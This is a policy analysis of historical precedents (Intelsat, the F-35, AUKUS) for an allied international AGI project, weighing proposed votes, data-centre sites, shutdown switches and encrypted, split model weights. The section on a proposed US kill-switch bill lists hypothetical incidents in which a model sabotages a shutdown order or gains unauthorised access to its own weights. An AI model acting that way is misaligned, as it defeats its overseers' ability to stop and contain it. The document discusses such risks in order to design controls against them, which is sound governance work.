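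American policy outside the treaty was stricter still. According to Sebesta, President Johnson approved a directive in September 1965, a year after the founders signed, that forbade American agencies to give help that would significantly encourage other countries' communications satellites. Foreign governments that asked for satellite or launcher technology had to promise in writing to use it according to Intelsat's rules. Another directive restricted transfers of missile technology to France, which was building its own nuclear force. Johnson loosened the satellite policy slightly in 1967, after NASA's administrator warned that it irritated the Europeans. A NASA paper cautioned that Intelsat's main members had to feel they were "partners and not puppets".

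France and Germany tested the policy in 1968, when they asked NASA to launch Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites they were developing. NASA offered to launch them for a fee if they were experimental. The Symphonie directors took this as a refusal to launch any European satellite that might carry paying traffic, and chose a European rocket instead. That rocket failed in 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. The two governments then had to return to NASA and accept its conditions.

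Europe then built its own launcher, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later won most of the world's commercial launches. The American restrictions delayed a competitor for some years and then helped to create one. Sebesta treats uncertainty about American launches as only one cause of the decision to build Ariane, along with France's wish for independence and quarrels within Europe.

### The definitive agreements

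Negotiations on permanent arrangements began in February 1969 and took more than two years. The resulting *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) took effect on 12 February 1973. COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979, after a transition. Each country had one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. A board of about 20 governors ran the business, with votes based on each member's use of the system.

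No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used or invested. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. It could make an important decision in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it
- all the governors except three supported it, whatever their votes

With 40% of the votes, the United States could block a decision under the first rule, because the others had only 60%. But the second rule let 17 governors on a board of 20 overrule the American governor and two allies. The United States had therefore lost the veto it held for the first eight and a half years, and needed the support of three other governors to block a proposal. To pass one over opposition, it also needed at least three, with about 27% of the votes between them.

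The United States kept some control through its rockets, because Europe had no working launcher of its own. The new agreement allowed separate regional satellite systems, and Intelsat's opinions on them were only recommendations. In October 1970, however, the US State Department had told the Europeans that it would launch their satellites unless Intelsat found against them. The Europeans took this to mean that two-thirds of Intelsat's 77 members would have to vote no, so 26 supporters would be enough. Four months later, after lobbying by COMSAT and the aerospace industry, the department said that two-thirds had to vote yes, which meant 52 supporters if every member voted.

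The United States eventually turned against Intelsat's monopoly. A small American company, Orion, and other would-be competitors began to challenge it in 1983 (Cowhey and Aronson, *Great Satellite Shootout*), and President Ronald Reagan approved competition the following year. Fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic, and the end of the Cold War removed the original political motive for the system. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

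### Intelsat as a model for AGI

The case clearly supports the claim that the United States will accept limits on its control of a valuable technology if it gets influence and speed in return. The limits were real, since COMSAT needed allied votes from the start and gave up its veto in 1973. But the United States sacrificed little by accepting them, because it cared most about the choice of satellite and expected to make that choice early, while it had the most votes.

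Forethought also argues that Intelsat achieved its aims. There is good evidence that Intelsat achieved global coverage quickly, but weaker evidence that it won the Cold War contest in communications. The Soviet-led alternative, Intersputnik, stayed small, but the Soviet Union had little need for an international network because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. American films and television might also have spread through the developing world without Intelsat.

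Intelsat's interim deal may be harder to repeat for AGI. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so a promise to renegotiate had value for Europe. If AI systems speed up AI research, the American lead could grow instead. Forethought acknowledges that this would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. Allies would also have less reason to trust a promise to renegotiate, because the most important decisions might be made before the renegotiation began.

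Military use is a larger difference. Intelsat excluded specialised services for military purposes, and armed forces built separate satellites for their secret traffic. American arms export rules kept Intelsat from getting much of the technical information behind those satellites. Governments could share the civilian network because they could keep the military ones separate. The same AGI system might write software, plan cyberattacks and design weapons, so building a second system would not by itself separate civilian from military use. Forethought suggests limiting full membership to a few close allies, perhaps the Five Eyes, and hopes that AI might help detect military misuse.

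Satellites also threatened allies less than AGI does. They endangered some cable and radio businesses, whereas AGI could replace much of a country's workforce and upset the military balance. An ally might accept a minority vote on telephone circuits but refuse one on AGI. Forethought sees an advantage in the higher stakes, since even a small fraction of AGI's benefits might be worth an enormous amount. But that would attract allies to an agreement only if they believed they would receive their share.

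Bargaining power has also changed. The United States did not depend on its allies' technology to build satellites, but American AI companies now depend on Dutch and Taiwanese chipmaking. This could win allies better terms but also slow the talks. The US government has less leverage over American companies than it had in 1962, when it controlled every American rocket and AT&T could not have put a network into orbit without its help. It has no comparable monopoly in AI, so MacAskill's plan, which adapts Intelsat's weighted votes, would need the companies' cooperation or a stronger law than the Satellite Act.

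Another objection is that a shared project would spread the technology. If nine governments helped to build AGI, their staff would learn how, and any of them could later leave and start a competing project or leak what they knew. Forethought leaves this problem open. It thinks sharing some technology would prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but that a project should restrict the few technologies that favour attackers.

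Intelsat offers a partial answer, because its members received a service and some satellite know-how but not the rockets. An AGI project could similarly let members use the finished models while a smaller group held the weights and training methods. But model weights, unlike a rocket programme, can be copied onto a disk and stolen. Europe also responded to being denied launchers by developing its own, Ariane. An American official could conclude that sharing too much would spread AGI quickly, but that sharing too little would eventually spread it too, by leading allies to build their own.

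## The F-35 and AUKUS: building weapons jointly under US export law

Intelsat's members shared a civilian satellite network, but the United States also builds weapons with its allies. Its arms export rules (ITAR) limit what each ally may see. The United States developed the F-35, a stealth fighter, with eight partner countries, and Belfield models his AI partnership on that program. Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS, a security pact, in September 2021, and they plan to develop AI and other technologies together.

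### What the F-35 partners paid

The Pentagon started the F-35 programme in 1996, under the name Joint Strike Fighter, and gave Lockheed Martin the main development contract in 2001. The Pentagon planned from the start to sell the aircraft abroad, unlike the earlier F-22. The Congressional Research Service (2007) expected the F-35 to be the first stealth aircraft the United States exported.

Allies could join the development phase at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. The figures below come from *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The aircraft numbers are American planning estimates, not orders.

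| Country | Level | Payment | Share of development cost | Planned aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | $2,056 million | 5.0% | 150 |
| Italy | II | $1,028 million | 2.5% | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | $800 million | 1.9% | 85 |
| Turkey | III | $175 million | 0.4% | 100 |
| Australia | III | $144 million | 0.3% | 100 |
| Norway | III | $122 million | 0.3% | 48 |
| Denmark | III | $110 million | 0.3% | 48 |
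| Canada | III | $100 million | 0.2% | 60 |
| All partners | | $4,535 million | 10.9% | 722 |
| United States | | $36,946 million | 89.1% | 2,443 |

The partners' payments toward F-35 development were fixed. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) warned that the agreements did not oblige partners to share later cost increases, so the United States might have to pay nearly all of them. Over the next three years, the development estimate rose from $33.1 billion to $41.5 billion, and the United States covered the whole increase while the partners' total stayed at $4.5 billion.

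The United States initially wanted Britain to pay 10% of the development cost, but the British budget covered only 6.2% of the estimate at the time. The United States accepted the smaller share in return for concessions on the disposal of project equipment and on sales to third countries. It then lowered its contribution targets for the other partners in proportion.

Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion, which he considers comparable to the cost of building and running a cluster for a 10^29 FLOP training run. The audits do not support this figure, which is nearly ten times GAO's 2006 estimate for development and closer to the cost of developing and buying the entire American fleet. GAO put that total at more than $250 billion in 2006. The Pentagon now expects it to reach $536.3 billion, and expects the programme to cost $1.93 trillion over its lifetime,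 including fuel and staff, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026). Development costs have risen since 2006, by about $19 billion in the latest revision alone, but remain far below $400 billion.

The error makes the F-35 look like a better financial precedent than it is. Its foreign partners paid roughly a ninth of the development cost of about $40 billion. Under MacAskill's plan, eight allies would provide $150 billion, about 33 times what the F-35 partners paid, before adjusting for inflation.

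### What the partners received

As the only Level I partner, Britain got ten posts in the American programme office. It also helped set the aircraft's requirements and choose the main contractor. Each of the five Level III partners got one post and no direct vote on requirements.

Access to information was more equal. GAO reported that by 2003 partner staff at every level could read most of the same unclassified documents, though the United States kept some files for Americans only. Canada contributed about a twentieth as much money as Britain but could therefore see much of the same information. Partners would also receive their aircraft before later foreign buyers, and some could earn a levy on sales to those buyers.

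Partner governments also wanted contracts for their companies. Some earlier joint programmes had guaranteed each country work in proportion to its payment, which tended to raise costs. The Pentagon instead wanted companies to compete for F-35 work, and had Lockheed Martin run the competitions. Some governments told the US Government Accountability Office that they would struggle to keep domestic political support unless their industries won contracts worth about as much as the governments had paid.

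Lockheed Martin responded by signing agreements with some governments and suppliers about the work they could bid for. In at least one case, it promised a foreign company specific work without a competition. Pentagon officials said they did not know exactly what the agreements contained but supported them as a way to secure partners' participation. They admitted that such promises departed from the competitive approach and hoped they would be rare.

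British industry has done well from the programme. BAE Systems was the programme's largest subcontractor by 2010, as Moore, Young and colleagues (2010) note in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*. In one recent contract, 9% of the work is planned for Warton in England, 4% for Cameri in Italy and 59% for Fort Worth in Texas, according to Air Data News' *Lockheed Martin secures $1.14bn contract modification for 198 F-35s*. Britain's 9% is nearly double its share of the development payments, though one contract may not be typical.

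Countries that paid nothing towards developing the F-35 have also bought it. Breaking Defense counts 19 foreign customers, more than twice the original number of partners. Allies offered a junior place in an AGI project might also prefer to wait and buy the finished service. To persuade them to join, membership would have to bring work, influence or early access that ordinary customers could not get.

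### Licences inside a joint programme

Countries that joined the F-35 programme were still subject to ITAR. Under these rules, an American company generally needs State Department approval before it sends a weapon, a component or related technical data to anyone abroad. It also needs approval to provide a "defence service", which can mean just giving a foreign client expert advice.

A sensitive F-35 transfer could go through three stages, as GAO described them in 2006:

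1. The company discussed a draft application with Pentagon officials. This could take up to six months, but it usually shortened the formal review.
2. If the Air Force lacked the authority to disclose the information to that country, a committee from several departments had to grant an exception. Its members tried to agree within 10 days and could negotiate for up to 20 more before the chairman decided. Separate committees dealt with stealth and encryption.
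3. The State Department ruled on the licence, with technical advice from the Pentagon.

The F-35 programme needed more than 400 export approvals and amendments in its early phase, and officials expected the next phase to need over 1,000. One partner government told GAO that some of its companies had been unable to bid for work because licences took too long.

In 2002 the State Department approved a faster route for unclassified, low-technology items, with a target of about five days. By 2006, only three of the 46 eligible American companies had used it. Many of the others chose ordinary licences because the fast route required expensive record-keeping and data security.

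American companies could also send foreign bidders drawings and specifications without a licence, but they could not explain their design methods, engineering analysis or manufacturing know-how. A supplier can make a door panel under those limits, but a joint AI laboratory could hardly operate under them, because its researchers would spend much of their time explaining methods to one another.

Joint work also put pressure on the controls on technology transfer. Some Pentagon officials confirmed to GAO that the programme's goals had influenced decisions about releasing technology, when disclosure policy should have limited the goals. An American opponent of an AGI partnership could fairly cite this, because a joint project's schedule gives officials a reason to approve transfers they might otherwise refuse.

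### Britain and the source code

Britain paid more than any other partner, but it did not get the F-35's source code, the human-readable instructions programmers need to change its software. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the defence procurement minister, told a Senate committee he would not sign the production agreement unless Britain gained more "operational sovereignty" over its jets, according to Government Executive's *British demand better access to fighter jet program* (2006). FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reports that Australian officials made a similar threat.

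President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair issued a joint statement on the dispute that year. FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty* quotes their promise that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft, though officials still had to work out the details. Britain signed the production agreement in December and, according to The Independent, claimed to have gained "complete operational sovereignty" over the 150 aircraft it planned to buy.

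In late 2009 the United States announced that it would not release the F-35's source code to any partner. Instead, a central facility would write software changes and distribute them to every country that flew the jet. The British defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed for now and expected to receive the rest. Moore and colleagues, who work at a British university, were less satisfied. They thought other countries would ask how Washington would treat them if it treated its closest ally this way.

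Both governments could claim to have kept the 2006 bargain, because it described what Britain could do with the aircraft, not which files it would hold. But a country that cannot change its own software has to rely on others to do it. GAO reported in 2026 that the American programme office still manages support for all the partners and foreign customers. An ally joining an AI project would be safer with an agreement that named the items it would receive, such as model weights or training code.

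### Turkey's removal

Turkey had joined at Level III, made parts for the aircraft and planned to buy about 100 of them. In July 2019, as The EurAsian Times recounts, the United States removed Turkey from the programme because it had acquired the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the system would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35.

Congress then made the decision harder to reverse. It restricted deliveries to Turkey, according to an updated edition of the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2018). Congress also directed savings from the programme towards finding new suppliers for Turkish-made parts and converting Turkey's aircraft for the US Air Force.

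Turkey's place in the F-35 supply chain did not protect it from expulsion, because other companies could make the same parts. The Netherlands and Taiwan would be harder to expel from an AI project, because ASML and TSMC have no ready substitutes. An ally that contributed mainly money would be closer to Turkey's position.

The AI equivalent of the S-400 would probably be Chinese technology. If a member ran Chinese models on government networks or bought Chinese AI chips, Washington might argue that China could use them to learn about the joint project. Members would want to know in advance which purchases would get them removed from the partnership.

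### The two parts of AUKUS

AUKUS has two pillars. Under Pillar I, Australia is to get conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. It plans to buy American submarines first and later build a new class with Britain. Under Pillar II, the three countries develop advanced technologies together, including AI, autonomous systems, quantum technologies, cyber tools and hypersonic missiles.

Pillar II of AUKUS is a closer precedent for an AI partnership than the better-known submarine program. It requires companies and researchers in three countries to exchange technical knowledge regularly, not just deliver finished equipment.

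In June 2025 the Pentagon opened a review of AUKUS. The review ended in December with the United States still in the pact, but for six months Australia could not be sure of an agreement on which it had based much of its defence planning. A change of American administration could create the same uncertainty for members of an AGI partnership.

### The AUKUS export exemption

#### Why close allies still needed licences

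ITAR applies to every foreign country by default. Being an ally makes approval more likely but does not remove the need to apply. Canada had its own exemption, and earlier treaties had created narrower ones for Britain and Australia. Even so, British and Australian companies were usually among the most frequent recipients of licensed American defence exports, and so accounted for much of Washington's licensing work.

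#### What Congress required

Congress provided for a broader exemption in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, which became law in December 2023. The administration first had to certify that each partner's export controls were comparable to American ones and that the partner had created a similar exemption for the United States.

Australia changed its law in 2024. One change made it an offence to pass controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit, which resembles the American rule on deemed exports. The US administration certified Australia and the United Kingdom that August. The State Department (2024) then published an interim rule that took effect on 1 September, according to Thompson Hine's *State Department Largely Adopts Proposed Rule Extending License Exemptions* (2024). The rule was somewhat more generous than the May draft. The department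 had removed some technologies from the list of exclusions and dropped a requirement that users obtain a certificate for certain equipment, according to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*.

#### What the exemption covers

The final rule, in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), allows transfers without a licence if they meet these main conditions:

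- The transfer takes place within the United States, Britain or Australia, or between them.
- Everyone involved is a national government agency, an American company registered with the State Department, or a British or Australian "Authorized User" that the governments have vetted.
- The technology is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value is below the level at which the department must notify Congress, and the transfer does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

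Classified material can qualify. In response to complaints about the geographical limit, the department added a separate exemption for equipment that supports the three countries' forces when they deploy elsewhere.

American control continues after the transfer. If a British company uses American technical data to make a component, it needs US permission to send that component to a country outside the pact. The department rejected a proposal to let AUKUS members approve transfers to other NATO and Five Eyes countries themselves.

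#### What remains excluded

The excluded list covers many missile and rocket technologies, technical data on nuclear weapons, some classified equipment for attacking satellites, and certain features that prevent reverse engineering of weapons. It also covers some submarine technology, although submarines are the main purpose of Pillar I. One critic warned that this would disrupt both pillars. The department answered that it had to keep reviewing individual transfers to protect critical technology.

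An American company may need a licence to advise an ally even if it shares no American secrets. In one example put to the department, the Australian defence ministry hires an American company to advise it on a classified electronic system, and the company uses only information that Australia supplies. The department replied that the exemption does not cover such classified services, because the department also regulates the use of American expertise. An American researcher who helped an allied team with a military AI system could face a similar restriction.

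Most commercial AI falls under the Commerce Department's rules (EAR) instead. Commerce eased its licence requirements for Britain and Australia in April 2024, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Export License Requirements for Australia and the U.K. Significantly Eased* (2024). An AGI project with both civilian and military uses would probably have to satisfy both departments.

#### Who was left out

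One commenter on the interim rule asked the State Department to add Canada to the new arrangement, or at least to rewrite Canada's existing exemption to match it. The department declined because the law extended the arrangement only to Britain and Australia. Canada did get the faster licence processing that the same act required for all three countries.

MacAskill proposes eight countries as founders alongside the United States. Britain and Australia have the AUKUS exemption, and Canada has its own. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea have neither. If all eight joined, staff from these five countries would need licences for work that their British colleagues could do without one, unless the United States passed new legislation.

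### Whether transfers became faster

The best available evidence comes from the State Department, which has an interest in showing that its reform worked. By December 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users. Officials reviewed three months of licence requests and found that about 18% involved technology on the excluded list. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. Congress had set a limit of 30 days for applications linked to government agreements and 45 days for others.

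So even excluded technology can move fairly quickly, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the department did not report how many transfers had used the exemption or how long comparable applications took before 2024. Some of the other 82% of requests would still need a licence, because a transfer can fail another condition, for example if one of the companies is not an Authorized User.

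The number of registered users is also a poor guide to how much they use the exemption. In 2006, the F-35's fast route had 446 approved foreign companies, but only three American companies had ever used it. One commenter on the AUKUS rule complained that enrolling as an Authorized User was slow, burdensome and inconsistent between countries. Many routine transfers have probably become faster because they no longer need a licence, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

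### The price of entry

For allies, accepting American control was a bigger concession than paying to take part. Canada joined the F-35 programme for 0.2% of the development cost, and the AUKUS exemption requires no contribution to a common budget. But Britain and Australia had to satisfy American officials that their laws were strict enough, and F-35 partners had to rely on software they could not change. The United States could also punish a partner for buying arms elsewhere, as it did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme.

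Washington could agree to the F-35 programme and AUKUS because it kept control of the most sensitive technology and of transfers to other countries. The same conditions would suit Belfield's partnership but would be harder to combine with MacAskill's, which gives allies votes. Neither weapons programme gives its foreign members comparable power over American technology.

An American official might conclude that the United States could safely share AI on similar terms, but might also ask why it should share development at all, when it sells the F-35 to countries that didn't help develop it.

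### Years of law and months of AI

AUKUS members needed almost three years to get from their first announcement to a working exemption:

| Step | Date | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders announce AUKUS | September 2021 | 0 |
| The defence act becomes law | December 2023 | 27 |
| State Department proposes the exemption | May 2024 | 31 |
| Exemption takes effect | September 2024 | 35 |
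| State Department publishes the final rule | December 2025 | 51 |

AI can change enormously in that time. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the AUKUS announcement, before Congress provided for the exemption. GPT-4 came out about four years after GPT-2 and, by Belfield's figures, used 10,000 times as much training compute. AUKUS took slightly longer than the gap between those two models to reach its final rule.

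The F-35 has moved even more slowly. Britain joined the development phase in January 2001, according to the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program, and most partners expected their first aircraft between about 2012 and 2015. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) found the programme more than a decade behind schedule and $183 billion over its original cost estimates. In 2026 the Pentagon had still not certified the computers in the newest jets for combat, so it was using those jets only for training.

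Individual licences could delay an AI project too. The most capable models take months to train, so a joint team could probably tolerate a single wait of 16.6 days. But a team that needed separate approval for every new method would fall far behind a company whose engineers can share methods without asking permission.

A later project might move faster than AUKUS, because the three governments now have a law, a vetting system and a list of exclusions that others could copy. Congress could also include a standing permission for exchanges between members in the law creating an AGI partnership. But certifying Britain and Australia took eight months after the act passed, even though both already worked closely with American export officials. Countries such as Germany or South Korea might need longer, so allies would have to start changing their laws well before Washington was ready to sign an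 agreement.

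## Terms on membership, votes, sites and access

A partnership would have to leave the United States enough control that it would join, and give allies enough say that they would contribute money and chips. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill proposes giving allies influence over a few important decisions and letting the United States run the project day to day. Belfield would let allies advise but not vote.

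| Term | MacAskill | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, without China or Taiwan | US allies including Taiwan, without China |
| Decisions | Votes by share, 52% of them American | Washington decides after consulting allies |
| Frontier training elsewhere | Only with the project's approval | Gradually starved of the best chips |
| Developer | One or more existing companies, under contract | A partnership with existing companies |
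| Data centres | Half in the United States | All in the United States |
| Emergency shutdown | Switches for the leaders of all founders | No shared switch proposed |
| Model weights | Encrypted and divided among founders | Under American guard, with copies possible abroad |

MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong and offers them for others to criticise. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), a forum copy of the plan, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI systems safe.

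### Members

MacAskill admits that limiting the founders to nine countries is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that forming a democratic coalition matters far more than widening it. A coalition representing 100 million people represents 100 million times as many as a dictator does, while extending it from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies the number by only ten or so. This argument works only if the alternative is a dictatorship, and it is unlikely to satisfy the governments left out.

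#### China

MacAskill leaves China off the list of founders because he presumes Washington would refuse it. Washington would probably also object to his plan to let China join later as an ordinary member. His draft treaty lets every member country buy frontier chips (the H100 or better), which conflicts with American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Rejecting a country that is willing to invest and obey the rules would also require a two-thirds vote, so the United States might be unable to keep China out alone. After joining, China could buy up to 23% of the shares, because the draft sets no limit for a single buyer. It would then have more votes than the eight allied founders combined.

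Belfield's plan avoids these problems by excluding China altogether, but this leaves China with no stake in the project and more reason to race against it.

#### Taiwan

MacAskill excludes Taiwan from the founders to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get shares at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories. Washington would gain the factories without adding another founder whose consent it might need. Taiwan would give up a founder's rights at the start, though China might never join.

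Belfield includes Taiwan because TSMC makes the chips the project would need. Taiwan could instead take part through a side agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to limit AI development, with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council. It cites Taiwan's three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections. A similar agreement could cover Taiwan's chip factories without settling whether Taiwan may sign as a state.

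### Votes in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill and Hadshar reject one vote per country because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. They also reject one vote per person, because a country with AGI might multiply its population quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. They prefer fixed shares, with more votes for larger countries.

In MacAskill's plan, votes follow shares in the project, as they did in Intelsat. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. In the draft treaty published by Forethought, these include:

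- which company develops the AI
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- which non-members are in good standing
- how to enforce the agreement, and whether to amend it

The United States holds 52% of the shares and the other eight founders together hold 15%, for a total of 67%, just above two-thirds. If all shares carried votes and nobody outside the group supported a proposal, the founders would have to be almost unanimous to reach two-thirds. If the eight allies split their 15% equally, each would have just under 1.9% of the votes, and losing one would reduce the founders' total to 65.1%.

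But some shares carry no vote, because companies and individuals may buy from the 23% on general sale and only countries may vote. MacAskill doesn't specify whether major decisions need two-thirds of all shares or only of voting shares. If only voting shares count and companies hold the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and can make major decisions alone. It reaches two-thirds once 22% of all shares carry no vote, because 52 is two-thirds of 78.

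The plan also reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing. It is unclear whether these carry votes, though the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The possible results are:

| Shares left out of the count | Votes counted | American share | Further votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| The reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
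| The 23% on general sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States could have this power from the first day. Because the 23% goes on sale in stages, the total starts at 77 or less if unsold shares don't count. The United States could then choose the developer and approve the first model spec before any outside investor had a vote.

#### The founders' consent

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five allies, and any four allies could block a decision. But the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so an American government with 52 of 77 votes could amend the treaty by itself and remove any protections the allies had negotiated.

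The consent rule would limit Washington little in daily work. The United States could still set budgets and run the project over allied objections, but it could not release a model or rewrite the rules if four allies refused. Allies could also ask to measure the two-thirds threshold against all shares, including those without votes. If companies held the whole 23%, the United States would then need 14.7 of the remaining 25 votes.

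MacAskill and Hadshar offer a simple model of why several governments are safer than one. They suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting autocratic power. The risk would be 20% if the American leader could act alone, but would fall to about 0.2% if he also needed five of the eight allied leaders to share his aim.

That figure assumes that events in one country have no effect on the others. Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out in a comment on the note that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own compatriots. One political movement could win power in several of the founding countries at once, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

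An ally could be a founder without getting a seat on the board of governors, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment get one. MacAskill doesn't say how the eight allies would split their 15%, but if they invested in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably fall below 1%.

### Belfield's consultation

Belfield considers three ways to give participating states formal votes: consensus, majority rule with one vote each, or extra votes for larger contributions, as in the International Monetary Fund. He thinks all three risk either deadlock or the others outvoting the United States, so he expects consultation instead.

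This would be much easier for an American President to accept. Allies could still negotiate conditions before joining, and Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most of them broadly satisfied because they could threaten to leave.

His timetable makes the threat to leave more useful. The project would begin with a pilot, then build a larger cluster of chips every one to two years if the previous stage had gone well. Each new cluster would need new money, so allies could regularly attach conditions or refuse to pay. But they could not stop a training run already under way, and a refusal would matter less if American companies were willing to cover the cost.

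### Training outside the project

American companies would give up the most under MacAskill's limits on frontier training outside the project, because they lead the field. His draft treaty is less strict than the "ban" in his summary, because it lets the project approve a run above 10^27 FLOP if it can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful extent.

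The list of major decisions does not include approving a run or changing the threshold. The United States could therefore use a simple majority to allow runs by American companies and refuse those by allied companies. This makes the restriction easier for Washington to accept but more dangerous for allies that have their own AI companies. These allies could protect themselves by making each approval a major decision or by having an independent body apply published criteria.

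Another Forethought note in the series proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Companies might resist this less than a general ban, though the author is unsure whether developers can technically separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

Belfield would not prohibit outside training. If his project succeeded, chipmakers would sell it their most advanced chips first, perhaps eventually to nobody else. The project could sell its old chips to licensed organisations in member countries once it had newer ones. Private developers could then join the project, train smaller models or build on the project's models. The United States would not have to impose an explicit ban, but a company unable to buy enough chips would be in much the same position as if it were legally barred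 from training.

MacAskill's plan also puts pressure on non-members. Countries that trained frontier models without permission, or attacked a member, would lose their good standing and all AI-related trade with members. If China refused to stop such training, Dutch, German and Japanese companies might have to give up Chinese customers. But these allies could influence the decision to penalize China, because judging a country's standing requires a two-thirds vote.

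### Contracts with the companies

Neither plan requires the government to take over the AI companies. MacAskill proposes hiring one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and attracting them with larger training runs than they could otherwise expect. Companies could also buy shares, though under the draft treaty only those worth more than $1 trillion would be invited to join as members. The project would own the models and other intellectual property.

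The American government would probably prefer this arrangement to nationalisation, and the companies would earn revenue from the work. But they would lose ownership of their most valuable product, so the contract would have to pay them very well. Allies would depend on a company subject to American law and probably with close ties to the American government.

A recent dispute shows how difficult a contract limiting the government's use of AI could become. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that Anthropic later asked for two exceptions, covering fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. One court has since blocked a key designation, and an appeals court upheld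 another.

An administration that rejected these limits from an American supplier is unlikely to accept them readily from foreign governments. Yet under the six-founder rule, four allies could refuse to approve a model spec that lacks these limits. Washington might ask to exempt military models from the vote, but allies would then lose control over some of the uses they fear most.

### Data centres and shutdown switches

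MacAskill places half the computing power in the United States to make the plan more attractive to Washington. The draft treaty puts the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries". Read literally, this wording could include the United States, so allies would want to add the word "other".

American companies might accept foreign sites. Anthropic is considering Australia among several countries for a second set of training data centres, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Hosting a site would let an ally prevent Washington from seizing all the project's chips, but the ally would have to pay for power and security. Belfield's sites, all in the United States and guarded by American security agencies, would reassure Washington but leave allies with no hardware if relations broke down.

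MacAskill also wants kill switches that the leaders of all founding countries can use to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. He doesn't say whether one leader could act alone. If one could, a quarrel or a mistake in any of nine capitals could halt the project. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown, which would defeat the switches' main purpose.

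American lawmakers have considered emergency shutdowns only under American control. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill that Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes in detail. It would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful model after a serious incident, such as:

- the model sabotages an instruction to shut down
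- it gains unauthorised access to its own weights
- its unintended actions cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage

The response would have to match the danger, and the company would carry it out. Even the US government would not get direct access to the company's servers.

Allies could ask for a similar right to request a shutdown after incidents defined in advance. Washington might agree, since an AI system that escaped human control would threaten Americans too. But this right would not protect allies against an American takeover, because their request would go to the government that was breaking the agreement.

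MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns part of the project's chips and may destroy its own. The United States might accept that, because nobody else could destroy its chips. Allies could deny it their half of the computing power, but not its own half.

Belfield's proposal for controlling chip exports describes another technique, in which chips would start a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. If a partnership used such chips, allies could prevent a run from starting, but the chips would not let them shut down a working system. Chipmakers would first have to develop this feature and build it into future chips, and Washington would still be accepting a foreign veto.

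### Dividing the model weights

MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights and divide the key among the founders, so that nobody could unlock the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He suggests dividing the key with a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one other point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and thus the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six people, the founders would use a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine.

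If any six of the nine key parts can unlock the model, six allies could do so without American consent. The founders could prevent this by splitting the key in two, giving one half to the United States and dividing the other among the eight allies so that any five could rebuild it. Unlocking the model would then require the same agreement as a major decision under MacAskill's consent rule.

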